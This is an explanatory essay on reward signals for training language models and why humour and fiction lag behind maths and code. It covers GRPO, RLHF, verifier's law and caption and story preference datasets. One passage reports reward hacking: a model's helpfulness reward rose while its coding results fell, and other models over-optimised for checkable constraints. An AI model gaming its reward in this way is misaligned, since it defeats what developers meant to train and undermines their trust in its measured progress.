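# Why humour and creative writing are harder to train into AI than analytical reasoning, and which reward signals exist for them

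## How reward signals train language models

Language models have improved fastest in mathematics and code, where a model can make millions of attempts while a second program marks each one right or wrong. No program can mark a joke or a short story that way. One view is that this explains why models are worse at comedy and fiction than at algebra. Some researchers respond that people can build usable scores for creative work. Others blame later training for making models repetitive, or think that part of taste will never fit into a written rule or a single number. These are all disagreements about rewards, the numbers that training uses to change what a model writes.

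### From prediction to rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In the first stage of training, which produces a base model, developers adjust the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a very large body of writing. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the base model for its reasoning system R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. The training text included many jokes, good and bad, but the model was trained to predict likely text, which need not be good. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed to a similar mismatch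 between predicting the next word of a web page and doing what a user asks.

Post-training is everything developers do to the model after that. It often begins with people writing good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on predicting those answers too. Ouyang's team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for this step. Imitation is limited because it gives the model other people's answers but no information about which of its own are better.

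In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, each answer gets a number called a reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody has to supply an example of a good answer. The adjustment works the same way whether the reward came from a calculator, a person or another language model.

### Eight sums and eight captions

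A reward means little by itself. Six out of ten is good news if the model usually gets four and bad news if it usually gets eight, so training needs a baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard method, gets its baseline from a second model, often about as large as the first, which learns to predict the reward. Shao and colleagues removed that second model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Their method samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer with the others:

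advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread. The update makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a stronger update. To keep training stable, a clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by shifting the probabilities, and a penalty, which some developers leave out, discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

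Suppose a model tries a sum eight times and gets it right twice. A checker gives 1 to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This is 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73 for each right answer and −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. The update therefore pushes the model strongly towards the two right answers.

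The model next writes eight captions for a cartoon, and a judge gives six of them 6 out of 10 and two of them 7. The mean is 6.25 and the standard deviation is again 0.433, so the captions with a 7 get +1.73 and the rest get −0.58, the same values that the right and wrong answers got in the arithmetic example. But the difference between a 6 and a 7 may only be random variation in the judge's scoring, and two other captions might get the 7s if the judge scored them again. The formula doesn't account for this variation, so it rewards a caption that happened to score one point higher as much as a correct arithmetic answer.

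| Group of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage, high scorers | Advantage, low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, two right | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Captions, six 6s and two 7s | 6.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Captions, six 2s and two 9s | 3.75 | 3.031 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Sum, one right | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Sum, four right | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

Because of the division by the standard deviation, a hopeless batch with two brilliant captions (the third row) produces the same push as a batch in which the judge could barely tell the captions apart. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls one effect of this division a "difficulty bias". Scores vary little on questions that a model almost always or almost never gets right, so those questions count more in the update than ones it gets right about half the time.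 *What Broke & Why* (2026) also describes this effect. Liu and colleagues proposed using the plain difference from the mean instead. The brilliant captions would then get +5.25 and the top captions in the close batch +0.75, which restores the size of the gap but doesn't show whether the gap is real.

Even so, the division lets developers train on many tasks at once when their rewards use different scales. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system that reads documents, gives this as a benefit. Every reward in that system came from an automatic check, though, so even a small gap between two answers' rewards was meaningful.

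If a noisy judge's errors are random, they should partly cancel over thousands of prompts, and training will be slow and wasteful but still move in roughly the right direction. Errors that consistently lean one way do more harm because their effects add up over many updates. A judge that slightly favours longer captions, for example, will repeatedly score them too high. One wildly wrong score can also distort a whole group. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) explains that normalising hides how far off the bad score is, since no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65, but also shrinks the differences among the other seven towards zero. Little research had examined noisy rewards in GRPO as of late 2025, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) described the interaction as underexplored.

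When all eight scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. For a sum, this happens when all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, had the same problem when they applied GRPO to creative writing. They dropped groups in which every piece scored very high, scored very low or broke the instructions, and replaced them with groups from new prompts.

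### Where the number comes from

The reward for the sum was verifiable, meaning that an automatic check computed it. Such a check may compare a final answer with a stored one, or run a program against a set of tests. *DeepSeekMath* used a trained scorer even for mathematics. Later in 2024, in *Tulu 3*, Lambert and colleagues gave training on automatic checks the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A correct answer earned 10 points and anything else earned 0. They used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half requests with checkable constraints, such as a required format. When they added a trained scorer's scores to the reward, results on one set of mathematics problems were noisier and worse.

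RLVR is attractive because it scales. To train R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps. That made about 5.3 million answers, all marked without a person reading them. The model's accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. By December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), was calling RLVR "the de facto new major stage" of training. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes the feedback as weak but scalable. Each answer yields only one bit of information, but this is enough because the bit is nearly always correct and takes almost no effort to produce.

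When no check exists, developers can use human choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on those predictions. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

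To turn comparisons into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains the assumption behind it: each item has a hidden strength, and people's choices reflect that strength with some noise. If the reward model gives caption A the score a and caption B the score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

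If the two captions have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. If A leads by one point, it should win about 73% of choices, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing because only the difference matters. During training, the reward model scores both answers in a pair, and the formula converts the scores into a probability that the human's choice would win. Training then adjusts the model to raise that probability. The calculation treats narrow and overwhelming preferences the same way. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), a paper on reward models for subjective tasks, describes this as a weakness of the method.

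A reward model's predictions can be no more consistent than the human choices it learns from. Ouyang's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, on prompts that ranged from summaries to short stories. When the team trained reward models on some labellers and tested them on the rest, the models predicted 69.6% of the choices correctly. That was accurate enough to be useful. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained this way to those of a model with 175 billion that was not. The procedure can also be used for creative work. Liao and colleagues trained a reward model for writing on 200,000 human-labelled samples, each with a prompt, two responses and a choice between them.

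An AI judge is a language model that evaluates outputs in place of a human or a specially trained scorer, often writing out its reasons before giving a verdict. DeepSeek used one to produce the comparisons for R1's helpfulness reward model. Its earlier model, V3, judged each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled because AI judges may be biased by position. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average difference in score. It also kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour longer answers. The final dataset had 66,000 pairs.

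Developers can give an AI judge a rubric, a written list of criteria, so that it doesn't rely on a general impression. WritingBench, a writing test used by Liao and colleagues, has five criteria for each of its 1,239 prompts. Rubrics suit the parts of a creative request that can be checked. In one example from Liao and colleagues, a client wants an advertising slogan of at most 15 words that starts with the letter X. A scorer that judges only writing quality gives 9.0 to a slogan that breaks these terms and 8.9 to one that keeps them, so it rewards the wrong slogan. A checklist catches this mistake but doesn't establish whether either slogan is good.

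Each of these scorers is a proxy for something people want, and training optimises the proxy. Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward without making the improvement the reward was meant to measure. DeepSeek saw this while training against its helpfulness reward model. The reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. The company therefore used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. Its report names writing as a task for which a reliable reward model is hard to build. Verifiable rewards are less prone to reward hacking, but *Tulu 3* still reports models over-optimising for checkable constraints.

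### What counts as creative, and as funny

Psychologists commonly call a work creative when it is new and some audience values it. It must meet both conditions, so neither a random string of words nor a competent copy of a famous poem counts. Neither condition can be judged from the text alone. Novelty depends on what already exists, including a model's own earlier output, so a caption that was fresh the first time is stale by the thousandth. Models tend to repeat a small set of outputs, a problem called mode collapse. Value depends on who is reading. By contrast, the right answer to a sum stays right regardless of who reads it or how often it has been given before.

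According to the incongruity-and-resolution account of jokes, the set-up leads the listener to expect one thing, the punchline breaks that expectation, and the listener then finds a second reading under which the punchline makes sense. For example, a man tells his doctor that he has broken his arm in two places, and the doctor tells him to stop going to those places. The listener first takes "in two places" to mean two points on the bone, then has to reread it as two locations to make sense of the reply. The account describes the structure of many jokes but doesn't measure how funny they are. Crossword clues and detective stories also set up a wrong reading and then replace it, but they rarely make people laugh.

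Writing a good joke and recognising one are separate abilities. An editor may pick the best caption out of a hundred and be unable to write one like it. Training on rewards also separates these tasks, with the model writing candidates and a scorer judging them. Best-of-n selection does the same, but the scorer only picks the best of n candidates and the model is not updated. Either the model or the scorer can fail. If a model writes eight captions and none is funny, even a perfect scorer can only reward the least bad. Liu and colleagues make the equivalent point about mathematics, that a model that never produces a correct answer gets no signal to learn from. They could test for this by giving base models eight tries at each problem and counting how often at least one was right. The same test for captions requires a scorer that can recognise a funny one.

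## The view that creative work lacks a usable reward

Some AI researchers think creative work is harder to train into AI than mathematics or code mainly because captions and stories can't be checked automatically. Jason Wei has given the best-known version of this argument. Wei helped create OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and later moved to Meta (Kim, *Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, 2025).

### Verifier's law

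Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to attempt. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

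Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He adds that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He reasons that a developer who can check solutions can use the results as rewards. If the checks are fast and accurate, the developer can make many updates, each carrying a lot of information.

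Without a reward, a developer has to rely on imitation. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei accepts that a model must first imitate until some of its attempts succeed. After that, he argues, a learner can only beat its teacher by making its own attempts and learning from the results. If he is right, a model that has only imitated published stories has no obvious way to write better ones.

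Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes competition answers trivial to check, and a thorough set of tests finds most errors in code in seconds. People can prepare these once and then use them to check millions of attempts. Comedy has no obvious equivalent. A program that compared new captions for a cartoon with a stored list of the best ones ever written would reward only copies, and would give a score of zero to a new caption that was funnier than all of them.

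As evidence, Wei observes that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years were easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without these properties would struggle to become popular, so the record consists almost entirely of checkable tasks. It is good evidence that AI gets better at those tasks, but we can't tell from it how much slower progress is on others. Wei also gives no unit for measuring verifiability, so his word "proportional" can't be meant literally. Another version of the essay on his site calls the idea "verifier's rule", which seems a better name for a rule of thumb.

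### Four tasks and five conditions

Wei divides verifiability into five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. Competition mathematics and code with tests meet most of these conditions, while cartoon captions and novels fall short in different ways.

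| Condition | Competition maths problem | Program with tests | Cartoon caption | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth | Yes | Yes, for whatever the tests cover | Weak, since audiences differ | Weak, and opinion shifts over decades |
| Speed | Instant with an answer key | Usually seconds or minutes | Seconds | About six hours |
| Scale | Millions of checks | Millions of checks | As many as there are raters | Very few |
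| Low noise | Very good | Good if the tests are thorough | Poor | Poor, with few readings to average |
| Gradable quality | No, only right or wrong | Partly, by tests passed or running time | Yes, but unreliably | Yes, but coarsely |

The maths problem fails on gradable quality, since an answer is either right or wrong. This matters little in practice because, as Wei suggests, scores can be averaged over many problems, which makes an improvement from 30% to 40% correct measurable. An answer key also checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same mark as sound reasoning. If the tests for the program miss a case, a faulty program can still pass and earn the full reward.

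Captions are easy to judge, since a person can read two in a few seconds and choose the funnier one without any training. Scale is a bigger problem, because someone would have to read every attempt, and the R1-Zero run described earlier produced about 5.3 million. An AI judge could read that many, but the model would then learn to write whatever that judge scores highly. Captions do worst on agreement and noise, which are easy to confuse. If 60% of people choose caption A over caption B, A may be funnier and some voters may have misjudged it, or there may be two audiences with different tastes. In the second case, more votes would only measure the size of each audience more precisely.

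A novel does badly on every condition. At 250 words a minute, a 90,000-word novel takes six hours to read. Reading a group of eight, as in the earlier GRPO examples, would take one person 48 hours and provide rewards for only one prompt. Each novel would get only one score, so a good opening and a bad ending in the same novel would get the same reward. Readers can also take decades to agree on a novel's quality. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly and had mixed reviews in 1851, and critics began to treat it as a masterpiece only in the twentieth century. Training a model on the first readers' reactions might well have steered it away from writing anything like *Moby-Dick*.

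If Wei's law is right, developers should find it easier to train models to write captions than novels. Captions are quick to read, so the main problem in training on them is the quality of the votes.

### What a noisy vote costs

Suppose one joke really is better than another, and independent raters each pick the better one 60% of the time. The figure is only an illustration. Count a vote for the better joke as +1 and a vote for the worse one as −1. The average margin should then be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A single vote has a variance of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, so the standard error of the average, which is the typical size of its random error, is √(0.96 ÷ n) for n votes. A common standard is that the margin should be at least two standard errors above zero:

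0.2 ≥ 2 × √(0.96 ÷ n), so n ≥ 4 × 0.96 ÷ 0.2² = 96

If raters pick the better joke 90% of the time, the margin is 0.8, the variance is 0.36, and the same calculation gives 2.25 votes, or three in practice.

| Chance that a rater picks the better joke | Expected margin | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1 | 396 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 96 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 21 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 8 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 3 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. Ouyang's labellers, who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, were in the part of this table where few votes are needed. If all their comparisons had been equally hard, that rate would mean each labeller picked the better answer about 84% of the time, and five votes would be enough. Two raters who are each right 60% of the time agree on only 52% of pairs, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected if both guessed at random.

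The difference between 96 votes per pair and three is enormous at the scale of modern training. If a developer sorted 5.3 million jokes into pairs and bought 96 votes on each, it would need about 256 million votes. At ten seconds a vote, that would take some 710,000 hours, or 355 years of full-time work for one person. Three votes per pair would take one person 11 years, so a company could get them by hiring a few dozen people for several months.

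Random errors partly cancel over a whole training run, so developers usually do better to collect one vote on each of many pairs than 96 votes on one. But each vote still carries very little information. However the votes are spread out, learning the same amount takes more than thirty times as many votes from raters who are right 60% of the time as from raters who are right 90% of the time.

Averaging also doesn't remove errors that raters share. If a preference for jokes that resemble ones they already know leads each rater to choose the worse joke 60% of the time, ninety-six votes will favour the worse joke by the same two standard errors, and a thousand votes will make the wrong answer look more certain. Similarly, Wei writes that in public rankings where people vote between two models' answers, the noise averages out with enough votes, but it remains unclear how much voters are responding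 to style and how much to correctness.

### The joke about atoms

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion from the history of software. Traditional programs automated jobs such as bookkeeping, where a person could specify every step. Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, argues that neural networks automate tasks people can verify, because a model can practise them. He says practice requires that the model can start afresh, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each one. Joke writing meets the first two requirements, since a model can write thousands of jokes and start afresh each time, but it lacks the automatic reward. For such tasks, Karpathy writes, developers have to rely on imitation or hope, "fingers crossed", that improvement on other tasks carries over. He lists creative work among the tasks that lag behind.

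Karpathy gave his best-known example in March 2026, on the podcast No Priors. *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reports his remark there that he had hardly typed any code since December because AI agents were writing it for him. But when he asked a leading model for a joke, he said, it still told him that scientists don't trust atoms because they make everything up, a joke models were already telling three or four years earlier. His explanation was that jokes are "outside of the RL", meaning that reinforcement learning doesn't cover them. His host, Sarah Guo, asked whether this meant that getting better at code wasn't making models better at jokes. He thought there might be a little carry-over, but "not a satisfying amount".

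This is an anecdote, and Karpathy gave no count of how often any model tells the joke. It also combines two faults, telling weak jokes and telling the same joke repeatedly. A missing reward could explain why the jokes haven't improved, but it doesn't so easily explain the repetition, since the training text contains a huge number of other jokes a model could tell. The rival view, that post-training narrows a model's output, more directly explains why this joke has become far more likely than the others.

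### What laboratories choose to work on

Karpathy added a second, commercial cause in an April 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes. He attributed the rapid progress in coding partly to unit tests, which give a clear yes or no, whereas writing is much harder to judge. He also said that coding is worth more to business customers, so laboratories assign the largest share of their staff to improving it.

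Later that month Karpathy told an audience of company founders that a model's strengths come from some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) contains an edited transcript of the talk and a summary he had a language model write. The summary expands his remark into a rough formula, in which a model's ability at a task depends on verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the formula is best read as a claim that a task needs all four. As an example, Karpathy said in the talk that GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 largely because someone at OpenAI decided to add a lot of chess data.

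OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described making such a choice at the expense of writing. In January 2026 a developer told him that users found GPT-5.2's prose unwieldy and harder to read than the older GPT-4.5's. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, Altman agreed and said the company had "limited bandwidth" and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. Good prose was just as hard to score when OpenAI built GPT-4.5, so a missing reward can't by itself explain why the newer model wrote worse. However, Altman was talking about readable prose in general, not jokes or fiction. He also had an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that implied OpenAI could fix the problem with more effort.

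Commercial interest and ease of checking are hard to separate as causes, because the tasks that are easiest to check are often the ones businesses pay for, but code offers one way to separate them. Laboratories care about code more than almost anything else, yet Karpathy complains that models often write bloated, repetitive and awkwardly organised code, even when it works. Tests establish whether a program runs correctly but don't measure elegance, and he suspects that training rewards aesthetics poorly or not at all. If elegance lags despite such strong commercial interest, that supports Wei's law, although the evidence is one programmer's impression.

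Other examples show that being able to check an answer isn't enough, because a reward only helps if someone decides to train on it. Karpathy describes asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Leading models may recommend walking because it is so close, overlooking that the car has to get there too. For years models also miscounted the letters in "strawberry". A stored answer would be enough to mark either question, so a lack of possible rewards didn't cause these failures.

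The two causes probably reinforce each other. If a task has no good check, a laboratory gets less improvement from each researcher it assigns, which gives it another reason to assign them elsewhere. Comedy has both problems, because it takes more work to improve and few business customers ask for it.

### Analysis that is hard to check

Wei's examples don't divide neatly into analysis and creativity, although people often describe the gap that way. The podcast episode *Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg* (Hoffman), named after an engineer who works on Anthropic's Claude products, is about why AI will win a Nobel before a Pulitzer, according to its title. One of Wei's examples is whether a diet is healthy. This is a scientific question, but answering it takes years of observing large numbers of people, whose health also depends on many other things. In terms of speed, scale and noise, it is at least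 as hard to verify as the quality of a cartoon caption. Wei also notes that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and that many scientific hypotheses are harder to test than to think of. Karpathy lists both strategic and creative work among the tasks that lag.

Programs can partly check some creative tasks. They can confirm that a slogan stays within a word limit, that a crossword grid fits together, or that a poem has fourteen lines. Training on such checks should improve the form of the work, but not necessarily its quality.

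How hard a skill is to train therefore depends on how easily someone can check the work, whatever its subject. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made a similar point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025, saying that models are good at a task if they can get a good feedback loop for it and struggle if they can't. This makes the usual comparison between competition mathematics and comedy somewhat misleading. Competition problems are an unusual kind of analysis, because the people who set them choose questions with definite answers that are easy to mark. A fairer comparison would be between jokes and business strategy or nutrition, where on this view the gap should be much smaller.

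It also means that the gap could change, since people can make some tasks easier to check, as Wei's answer keys and test sets do. Karpathy told the founders that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and that for writing he could imagine a "council of LLM judges" producing something reasonable.

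## The view that rewards can be built: learning from human choices

A reward can be any number that tends to be higher for better writing, and people already supply millions of such numbers when they vote on jokes and stories. Researchers who take this view mostly agree with Wei that nothing can check a joke the way a test checks a program, but they think a model trained on enough human choices can judge jokes well enough to provide a reward. The idea is the same as in RLHF, except that audiences replace paid labellers.

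The votes can't be the reward by themselves, because nobody has yet voted on the jokes a model will write during training. A reward model has to learn from the old votes how to score new text. Besides predicting the votes of the audience it learned from, it has to work on jokes by a different writer, usually a language model, and perhaps for a different audience.

### What the votes measure

The largest collection comes from *The New Yorker*, which prints a cartoon without a caption each week and invites readers to supply one. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) uses roughly 250 contests with public ratings. Together they have 1.5 million captions and more than 114 million ratings, or about 76 per caption. Members of the public rate captions as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. An algorithm chooses which captions to show them, and algorithms of this type usually collect more ratings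 for captions that are doing well. The magazine's editors separately pick three finalists, so the contest records both popular and professional taste.

Reddit, a discussion site where readers vote posts up or down, has far more kinds of writing but less control over who sees what. A story posted early collects votes for longer, and votes can also reflect the author's reputation. Paid comparisons avoid unequal visibility because each rater sees both jokes, but someone has to recruit and pay the raters. Clicks, likes and shares cost nothing extra to collect but are the furthest from a judgement of quality. A post may do badly because of its timing or limited exposure on the platform, and it may do well because it angered readers.

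Collecting more votes won't remove influences like these, so researchers have to deal with them when they choose which votes to compare.

### Stories from Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, one user posts a premise and others reply with stories. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) used the forum's votes to build pairs of stories in which the one with more upvotes is the winner. They dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens, and required the two stories' upvotes to differ by at least 25%. They also required the winner to have been posted later, so that having more time to collect votes couldn't explain its lead.

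Even then, the longer story won in 65% of pairs, so the team removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 later pairs for testing.

To find out whether the cleaning helped, the team trained the same small model on two less strictly filtered sets. With 395,000 pairs that were not controlled for posting time, accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that were controlled for posting time but not length, it reached 70%, and the model usually preferred the longer story. Training on the much smaller clean set gave higher accuracy than either. The comparison somewhat favours the clean set, because the team had cleaned the test pairs by the same rules.

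The best reward models picked the winner in 78% of test pairs. One was a model with 8 billion parameters trained using the Bradley-Terry formula, and another learned to answer "A" or "B". The best judge not trained for this task was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, at 73%. GPT-4.1 scored 70%, and small open models scored between 56% and 60%. Newer judges may well have closed the five-point gap. Writing out reasons first, which helps models with mathematics, lowered a trained model's accuracy to 72%.

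These models seem to have learned something about writing, though it may be one forum's taste in stories. Fein and colleagues found that inner reflection, self-referential storytelling and witty or dark dialogue predicted a win, while long stretches of world-building predicted a loss. A simple model that used only readable features like these picked the winner 61% of the time. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they found that many of the winners had a twist or a surprising joke.

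The results were much weaker on stories by language models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model chose the best and worst for each prompt. Then 46 crowd workers compared the two, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They agreed with the reward model 56.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. By the earlier vote calculation, detecting a preference this slight takes about 240 independent votes. The study collected at least 400, so the effect is probably real, although votes on the same pair aren't fully independent. It is still small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories. One possible reason is that stories by similar models on the same prompt don't differ much in quality, which would make them hard for even a good judge to rank.

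Fein and colleagues also tried their best reward model on five public tests of writing preferences, which consist largely of machine-written drafts and edited versions of them. The model scored between 47% and 54% on four of the tests and 67% on the fifth. During reinforcement learning, a reward model would see only machine-written text, so these scores and the 56.4% are a better guide to its usefulness as a reward than the 78% on Reddit stories.

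### The caption crowd and the cartoon editor

The New Yorker data has produced the strongest result for this view. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models two captions for the same cartoon and asked which one the crowd had rated higher. In the easier version, one caption came from the crowd's top ten and the other from around 1,000th place. In the harder version, one ranked in the 30s and the other in the 300s.

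OpenAI's GPT-4o did poorly at first, partly because it worked from its own written descriptions of the cartoons, and 23.5% of them contained mistakes. Correcting the descriptions raised its accuracy on the easier pairs from 70% to 73%. Asking it to take on a persona hardly helped, and its score did not change when researchers told it to imagine it was Bob Mankoff, the former New Yorker cartoon editor who created the contest.

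They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the crowd's choices through ordinary training on correct answers, without reinforcement learning, using 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons. For each pair, the model received the corrected description, both captions and an explanation of each joke by another OpenAI model, o1-preview. The team tested the fine-tuned model on 100 other cartoons and asked five well-known figures from the caption-contest world, including the real Mankoff, to judge pairs from 50 of those cartoons.

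| Judge | Top ten against about 1,000th | 30s against 300s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with prompting only | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o tuned on crowd choices | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Five experts, average | 78% | 61.6% |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84% | 66% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

The crowd doesn't appear in the table because its ranking is the answer key. Mankoff, a co-author of the study, did best among the experts. The comparison between the experts and the model is rough because the experts saw the actual cartoons and their easier pairs always included the crowd's first choice. They also judged only 50 pairs at each level, so their majority vote has a standard error of about five points. The tuned model seems to have been about as good as the experts at predicting this crowd.

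All the experiments together cost about $4,000, which is very little for a developer who wants a reward for New Yorker captions. This suggests that data about the audience was what had been missing. Better general reasoning had done less for humour. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models without this tuning could pick the funniest of several captions, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. GPT-4o scored 23% and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 16%, although o3-mini beat GPT-4o by 73% to 5.5% on multi-step arithmetic.

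Predicting a crowd's choices is different from having good taste, and professionals sometimes disagree with the crowd. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) gave the same kinds of pairs to a professional captionist, who agreed with the crowd on 60% of the easier pairs and only 40% of the harder ones, but scored 100% on older tests built from captions that had become finalists. They suggest that experts look for originality and craft while the crowd prefers more accessible jokes. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one person, and Zhou's experts agreed with the crowd far more often. If the difference is real, a developer has to choose between rewarding what wins votes and what an editor would print.

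Vural and colleagues also used the crowd's choices in reinforcement learning. A pair of captions with a known winner works as a multiple-choice question that a program can mark. Their models received a reward for picking the crowd's favourite. If the pick was right, they received further rewards for reasoning that referred to the picture and followed captionists' advice on style. After this reinforcement learning and earlier training on captionists' discussions and worked examples, a model with 72 billion parameters improved from 55.6% to 76.1% on an older ranking test, but stayed at about 51% on Zhou's harder pairs.

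This makes judging captions verifiable, but writing them is a different task. Zhou and colleagues propose using their tuned model to guide a caption writer, but they did not test this. It may be difficult, because the tuned model was right only 63% of the time on the harder pairs, which compared the crowd's 30th and 300th choices. Eight captions that a model writes for one cartoon could easily be closer in quality than those.

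### Fifty candidates and seventeen features

Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, describe a system that used learned preferences in a humour competition. SemEval is an annual series of contests for language-processing software, and its 2026 humour task asked for new jokes about a given headline or containing given words. People voted between pairs of entries, and the system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. Tikhonov and Ivanov argue that current models can produce plenty of plausible jokes and that the difficulty is knowing which one to use.

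The system first produces 50 candidates for each request. It prompts three models, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, to list associations and then combine some of them into jokes. Another prompting method brings out less probable answers, so that the pool isn't full of familiar jokes. A program removes candidates that break the length limit or omit a required word, then groups near-duplicates and keeps one from each group.

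To choose among the rest, the system needs a way to describe how jokes differ. Tikhonov and Ivanov had a language model read pairs of jokes that people had already compared and write seven to ten short notes on the differences in each pair. They grouped the several thousand notes, discarded small groups and merged overlapping ones. This left seventeen features, including dark humour, a clear punchline, economy of words and avoidance of cliché.

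A language model next compares two jokes on each feature. In one of the paper's examples, the first joke is about someone who knows all the digits of pi but forgets their order, and the second is about a friend with an irrational fear of pi. A score of 1 means the first joke fits the feature better, and 0 means the second does. The model scores this pair 1.0 for natural dialogue and 0.95 for a fresh perspective, but 0.05 for economy of words and 0.0 for purposeful wordplay.

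A regression, a statistical method, learns from human choices how much weight to give each of these 17 numbers when predicting which joke is funnier. For the contest, the choices came from Humor Arena, the pair's own website, where visitors had made 2,543 comparisons between machine-written one-liners. The training excluded comparisons in which a visitor called both jokes good or both bad.

Finally, the preference model compares candidate jokes in pairs, and a Bradley-Terry-style calculation turns the results into a ranking. Fifty jokes make 1,225 possible pairs, but comparing a well-chosen fraction of them can be enough. The top-ranked joke becomes the entry, so this is a form of best-of-n selection.

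Selection may not explain the system's win, because the joke-writing method was also elaborate and the paper doesn't include a comparison with a random pick from the same 50 candidates. The accuracy figures are more direct evidence. On Humor Arena's data, the method that compared jokes in pairs predicted 77% of people's choices, while a version that scored each joke separately predicted 45%. A language model asked directly which joke was better agreed with people only 37% of the time. That is oddly low for a choice between two options, since reversing every answer would give 63%, and the paper doesn't explain it.

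### From one audience to another

Tikhonov and Ivanov trained the same kind of preference model on three sets of choices and tested each version on all three. The first set consists of Reddit votes on jokes. The second contains choices by assessors, recruited through the data company Scale AI, who judged jokes written by humans and machines. The third is Humor Arena.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI | Tested on Humor Arena |
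|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

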